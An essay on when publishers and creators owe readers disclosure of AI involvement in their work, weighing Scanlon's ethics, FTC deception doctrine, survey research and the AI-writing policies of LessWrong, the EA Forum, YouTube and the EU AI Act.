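Publishers arguably owe readers a fact about a work's origin when a reasonable reader would otherwise assume something different and would care about the difference. If AI wrote a blog post, readers may well have assumed a person did, and many would care. Publishers don't owe readers the day a post was written, because readers assume nothing about it and hardly any of them care.

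A publisher needs to disclose how a piece was made only if readers would otherwise assume something false about it and would mind learning the truth. Readers may assume that a blogger typed a post she actually dictated, but few would mind, so she needn't mention it. Some may be curious about how many drafts she wrote, but they don't assume any particular number, so she needn't mention that either. An essay about her father's death that a model wrote from her notes meets both conditions, while an unsigned guide to descaling a kettle usually meets neither.

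### Expectations we create

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon explained how a duty like this can arise without a promise. In his 1998 book *What We Owe to Each Other*, he argued that if we carelessly or deliberately lead people to expect something of us, and they stand to lose a lot by relying on it, we must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. Suppose you tell a colleague that you are driving to the airport on Friday and will have room in the car, and she cancels her taxi. You haven't promised her anything. If your plans change, you needn't drive to the airport anyway, but you should warn her in time to book another taxi.

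A blogger can still use AI when her name and use of "I" lead readers to expect her own words. A label can warn them before they spend twenty minutes on the post or act on its advice.

Scanlon wrote about expectations of what someone will do, whereas these readers have a false belief about what the blogger has already done. That difference seems unimportant, since people can rely just as heavily on beliefs about the past. It matters more that he limited these duties to significant losses. A reader could lose a great deal by following an unchecked post about medication but loses very little by spending five minutes on a travel post.

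His broader theory helps with the smaller losses. Roughly, he held that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Readers can object to a principle that lets publishers keep quiet about using AI, because readers can't easily find out for themselves and a one-line disclosure would tell them. Publishers can object to requiring that disclosure because some readers will leave when they see it. But those readers would leave because they don't want what the publisher is offering, and the publisher has no strong claim to keep them by not telling them. Publishers have a better objection if readers treat them unfairly, for example by taking "AI corrected my grammar" to mean that AI wrote everything.

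American consumer law has a similar test. Under a 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent to mislead, so its test covers more than deception in the ordinary sense. But the test applies only to commerce, so it doesn't cover a hobbyist who publishes essays for free.

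The FTC is also cautious about calling silence deceptive. In 1984 it ruled that International Harvester had acted unfairly, but not deceptively, by failing to warn that its tractors could, in rare cases, spray hot fuel at a farmer who opened the fuel cap. The FTC distinguished half-truths from "pure omissions", in which nothing about the situation gives the seller's silence a particular meaning. It reasoned that buyers may be wrong about endless things a seller never mentioned. An unsigned guide to kettles is close to a pure omission, while a first-person essay under a real name is closer to a half-truth, because the name and the "I" already tell readers something about who wrote it.

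### When readers disagree

Reasonable readers care about different things. In May 2026, *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (Tremlett and Francis, 2026) announced rules on AI writing for a discussion site used by effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. One commenter, Nick Laing, wanted anything published under a person's name to be entirely in that person's words. He minded AI research much less, because readers can judge an argument for themselves but can't tell whose words they are reading. Another commenter, Brad West, disagreed, arguing that someone who repeats a chatbot's mistakes in their own words may be using AI worse than someone who checks the reasoning carefully and lets AI do the drafting. Dawn Drescher didn't care who did the typing, and asked why an AI ghostwriter deserved more attention than a human one.

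Under FTC policy, a practice can be deceptive even if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers. But the FTC doesn't protect people from every misunderstanding. In a 1963 decision, it gave the example of the few people who think that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. When a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim.

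By this standard, readers like Laing can justify a label even if most readers agree with Drescher. In experiments, most people also assumed that a personal message was the sender's own work unless somebody mentioned AI, so Laing's assumption isn't like the one about Danish pastry.

A label also takes little of the other readers' time. If it takes three seconds to read, 1,000 readers spend 50 minutes on it in total. It saves that much time if only five of them don't want AI writing and skip a ten-minute post. This calculation leaves out any burden on the author, and it doesn't justify every notice. A commenter called Austin complained about having to read past opening disclaimers that mentioned only copy-editing and feedback.

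### Who asked for it, what it is for and whether it is factual

*The Ethics of AI-Assisted Creative Work*, drmeta's essay about signal fraud and frame fraud, offers a more structured test based on who initiated the work, whether its purpose is expressive or transactional, and whether it claims to be factual. He calls work transactional when people exchange it for something such as payment, a grade or a professional evaluation, so that it serves as evidence of what its maker can do.

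The first two answers determine when to disclose. If you made the work on your own initiative and nobody gives you anything for it, drmeta thinks you may use AI without saying so. If somebody asked for it or gives you something for it, but not both, you should disclose when you present it. If both are true, as when a client commissions a report, you should disclose before the client commits, because you know how you plan to produce the report and the client doesn't. He rejects the excuse that nobody prohibited AI.

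Besides honesty, what publishers must contribute depends on whether the work is factual or imaginative. For factual work, they need to know enough to check what the model produces. drmeta compares relying on unchecked AI to handing your accountability to "a blackout-drunk intern". For imaginative work, he thinks publishers must supply the "founding vision", a sense of what the work is, what belongs in it and why it should exist.

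Under drmeta's test, a writer who posts the personal essay about a father's death on a free blog, without being asked for it, does not have to disclose that she used AI. If she charges five dollars for it, she must disclose the AI on the page. If a magazine commissions it for a fee, she must tell the editor before the magazine agrees to pay. In each case, she must make sure that the events in the essay happened.

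The answer for the free blog is hard to accept, because the writer's free readers form the same belief about her as her paying readers do, and the essay moves them for the same reason. The answer also conflicts with drmeta's own argument that concealment is a kind of fraud when an author could reasonably expect some of the audience to value a work's human origin. Readers of free work give the writer their time and trust, if not money. drmeta accepts something similar in a footnote, which says that if a friend casually asks for art, it would be wrong to send 1,000 generated pieces, because the friend would have to sort through them. But if giving their time entitles readers to disclosure, nearly anything published for strangers calls for it, and his question about purpose rarely makes a difference.

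An unsigned, ad-free guide to bleeding a radiator is an easier case. drmeta's test requires no disclosure, and neither does the general principle, because readers want a warm radiator and probably don't picture an author. His question about facts matters more here. Somebody should know enough about heating to notice if the model left out turning the system off first. If nobody has checked the guide, that is a material fact, and "no one has tested these steps" would help readers more than "made with AI".

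A history video about the 1906 San Francisco earthquake can mislead viewers in several ways at once if a synthetic voice reads an AI-written script over generated scenes that look like old film. Suppose the creator made it without a commission and earns advertising money from it. On drmeta's test, a disclosure when viewers see the video is then probably enough. If a museum had commissioned it, the creator would have to tell the museum about the use of AI beforehand. In both cases someone has to check the script against the historical record.

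But viewers can't tell from a label that reads only "contains AI" whether the footage is real, whether the narrator exists or whether someone who knows the history wrote the script. The general principle is more useful here than drmeta's questions because it applies to each of these facts separately. The creator should say what AI did, starting with the pictures, since viewers might otherwise take them for evidence.

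### The honest author's problem

Ordinary people don't seem to share drmeta's view that a work's purpose matters. Fang and colleagues' study of 727 people included a travel blog post, a software tutorial and an article about American history, as well as job and school applications. They found no significant difference between writing meant to entertain, to teach or to help readers evaluate the writer, though they could have missed a moderate one.

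Participants' answers depended much more on whether they imagined being the reader or the writer. Each participant considered one situation and answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary. Fang and colleagues assigned the two roles at random, so the gap reflects the role and not a difference between the people. They report that writers had 79.7 percent lower odds than readers of saying yes, which is not the same as 79.7 percent fewer writers saying yes. If 80 percent of readers had said yes, their odds would have been 4 to 1, and the writers' odds would have been about 0.8 to 1, which is about 45 percent.

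The paper presents this as the general gap between readers and writers, but it is the gap when the writer had no clear plan and let AI take the lead, with the researchers' other three measures of AI use also at their low settings. In their statistical model, that gap is −1.593 on a log-odds scale. If the writer instead steered the AI towards a definite plan, the model adds 1.547, which nearly closes the gap, leaving −0.046, or about 5 percent lower odds.

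The study reports that people want disclosure more when the writer couldn't have produced similar work without AI. The result may be the reverse, because an appendix and the main text label the descriptions that participants read in opposite ways.

Even writers who want to disclose their AI use have reasons not to. One participant wanted to disclose but feared that readers would assume the story was "more AI-assisted than it actually is". Fang and Lee (2025), in *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?*, list several pressures against disclosure, including fear of stigma, a low chance that readers will notice the AI, and the knowledge that few other writers disclose it. They compiled the list from earlier research and hadn't yet tested how the pressures combine.

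An honest author can lose out by disclosing that she used AI. Suppose disclosure lowers readers' esteem for her by an amount *d*. If she stays silent, she loses a larger amount *c*, but only if readers find out, which has probability *q*. On average, she loses less by staying silent whenever *q* < *d*/*c*. If exposure lowers esteem three times as much as disclosure, she does better by staying silent unless readers find out more than a third of the time. Experiments suggest that disclosure does lower people's opinion of an author, that exposure lowers it further, and that people seldom suspect AI, so many authors probably gain by keeping quiet.

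The problem can also get worse by itself. If careful authors stop disclosing AI use because readers think less of labelled posts, a larger share of the remaining labels will be on careless work. Readers will then reasonably think even less of labelled posts, giving other careful authors more reason not to disclose.

This doesn't excuse staying silent about the AI. Some of the esteem she loses is credit for sentences she didn't write, which she had no claim to. But readers are being unfair if they also dismiss ideas that are her own. She can reduce that risk by saying exactly what the AI did. Fang and colleagues do this in their paper, explaining that they used Grammarly for grammar and occasionally used ChatGPT to make their sentences more fluent before editing the results extensively.

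The people who run websites can also change the calculation, by making concealment easier to detect or disclosure less costly.

### LessWrong and the EA Forum

LessWrong's older guideline told authors who used AI to spend at least a minute on every 50 words (40 minutes for a 2,000-word post) and to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, LessWrong admits that the second requirement amounted to a ban, and that moderators enforced it much less consistently against established users than against new ones.

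Since March 2026, authors have had to put AI text in marked blocks that name the model. The rule exists to preserve posts as testimony, so it depends on who produced the words. It covers text that a model wrote, even if a person then edited it, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. It doesn't cover light editing, code or help with research.

Authors decide what to put in the blocks, but software rejects a post if the text outside them scores too high on an AI detector. Moderators make the final judgement, and their only definition of "substantially" is "know it when we see it". An author who stands behind a heavily edited post can message them beforehand and ask to publish it without the blocks. This is a reasonable response to a vague rule, though it depends on the moderators' judgement of the writing. It also doesn't solve the honest author's problem for newcomers,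 since moderators are unlikely to approve a new user's post if most of it is in marked blocks.

The EA Forum at first relied on authors' honesty, but from 7 May 2026 it required them to disclose AI-written text at the top of a post. In the comments, Owen Cotton-Barratt worried that authors might work in ways that avoided the notice, even if this made their posts worse. Toby Tremlett, who helped write the policy, replied that part of his reasoning had been to slightly discourage using AI for final drafting. This deterrent gave authors another reason to avoid the notice.

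The rule lasted eight weeks. Tremlett and Francis report that some people who hadn't used AI, or had used it only for research, added notices they didn't need. Others published low-effort AI posts and claimed in the notice that they had edited the text substantially. On 3 July the forum dropped the requirement and began scanning every post with Pangram's detector. Depending on its score, a post is now either unlabelled or labelled as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. Moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text go unlabelled. Authors can check the label while drafting, and they can dispute it by writing to the moderators or reporting their own post.

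Automatic labels largely solve the honest author's problem, because authors who don't disclose their AI use still get labeled unless they can fool the detector. But the labels put more of the risk on people who write without AI. The main danger under the old rule was that dishonest authors would mislead readers, whereas now the forum can do so by wrongly labeling an honest author's post, and the author has to convince a moderator of the mistake. Tremlett and Francis call the detector "remarkably accurate" but give no error rate. Its results also don't show whether anyone checked a post's claims or whether the ideas are the author's own, so authors still have good reason to explain how they worked, which the forum allows.

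### YouTube

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose AI material that looks realistic, such as footage of a tornado that never happened or a real person appearing to give advice they never gave. Creators needn't disclose cartoons, AI-written scripts or voice-overs cloned from their own voices. The creator of the earthquake video would therefore have to disclose the generated scenes but not the script.

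These rules mainly protect viewers' trust that what they see really happened. They do much less for viewers who want to know whether a person made the video. The exception is AI-generated music, which creators must disclose if it is the main focus of a video, even though a song isn't evidence that anything happened.

YouTube asks creators about AI when they upload a video. It announced in *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) that from May 2026 it would also add a label automatically if a creator hadn't answered and its systems detected significant photorealistic AI use. It moved these labels to a more visible place, directly below long videos and on top of short ones.

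Creators can usually remove a mistaken label by changing their answer. They can't remove it if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools, if the file carries standard metadata recording AI use, or if YouTube added the label after a manual review. This makes errors much easier to fix than on the EA Forum, but dishonest creators can remove accurate labels the same way. YouTube may penalise creators who consistently fail to disclose AI use, including by removing their videos or suspending them from the programme that pays creators. It also says that a label doesn't by itself limit a video's audience or earnings. This gives creators less reason to hide AI use, though viewers may still think less of them for it.

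### The European Union

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act legally requires some disclosure from people who use AI professionally. It has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, but the only Article 50 duty it delayed was the requirement that AI companies add machine-readable marks to what their systems produce. Companies with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, a law firm's guide, confirms that the amendment didn't postpone the other transparency duties.

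Under the Act, professional users must label deepfakes, which include realistic images, audio or video of people, places or events that would falsely appear authentic. Obviously artistic or fictional works can use a less intrusive notice. But *EU AI Act update*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, says that the Commission reads this exception strictly and treats a work that is both informative and creative as informative. The earthquake video would therefore probably need a clear label from the start.

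For text, the duty covers AI writing published to inform the public on matters of public interest. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2026) gives the example of a lifestyle article comparing how different diets affect a disease. The duty doesn't cover fantasy novels. The label must appear by the time readers first see the text, where they won't easily miss it, so a note on an About page like Fyodor's probably wouldn't be enough.

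But a publisher doesn't need to label such text if a person has reviewed it and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts, not just correct the spelling. The exception no longer applies if AI makes substantive changes after the review. Readers must also be able to find out easily who is responsible and how to contact them.

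Under the EU AI Act, publishers decide for themselves whether their content needs a label, so errors usually come up as disputes about a missing one. Anyone who suspects a violation can complain to the national authority, which enforces the rules with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Publishers can challenge a fine in court.

The exception for reviewed text suits readers who want accurate information and somebody to hold responsible for mistakes, but it doesn't help readers like Laing who want to know whose words they are reading. A newspaper can generate an article, have an editor check every fact and legally publish it without mentioning AI, whereas on LessWrong the same article would have to appear in marked blocks.

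The law also does little to protect someone who reads about grief to feel less alone. A personal essay about losing a wife probably doesn't count as informing the public on a matter of public interest, so a publisher could generate one and post it without a label or review.
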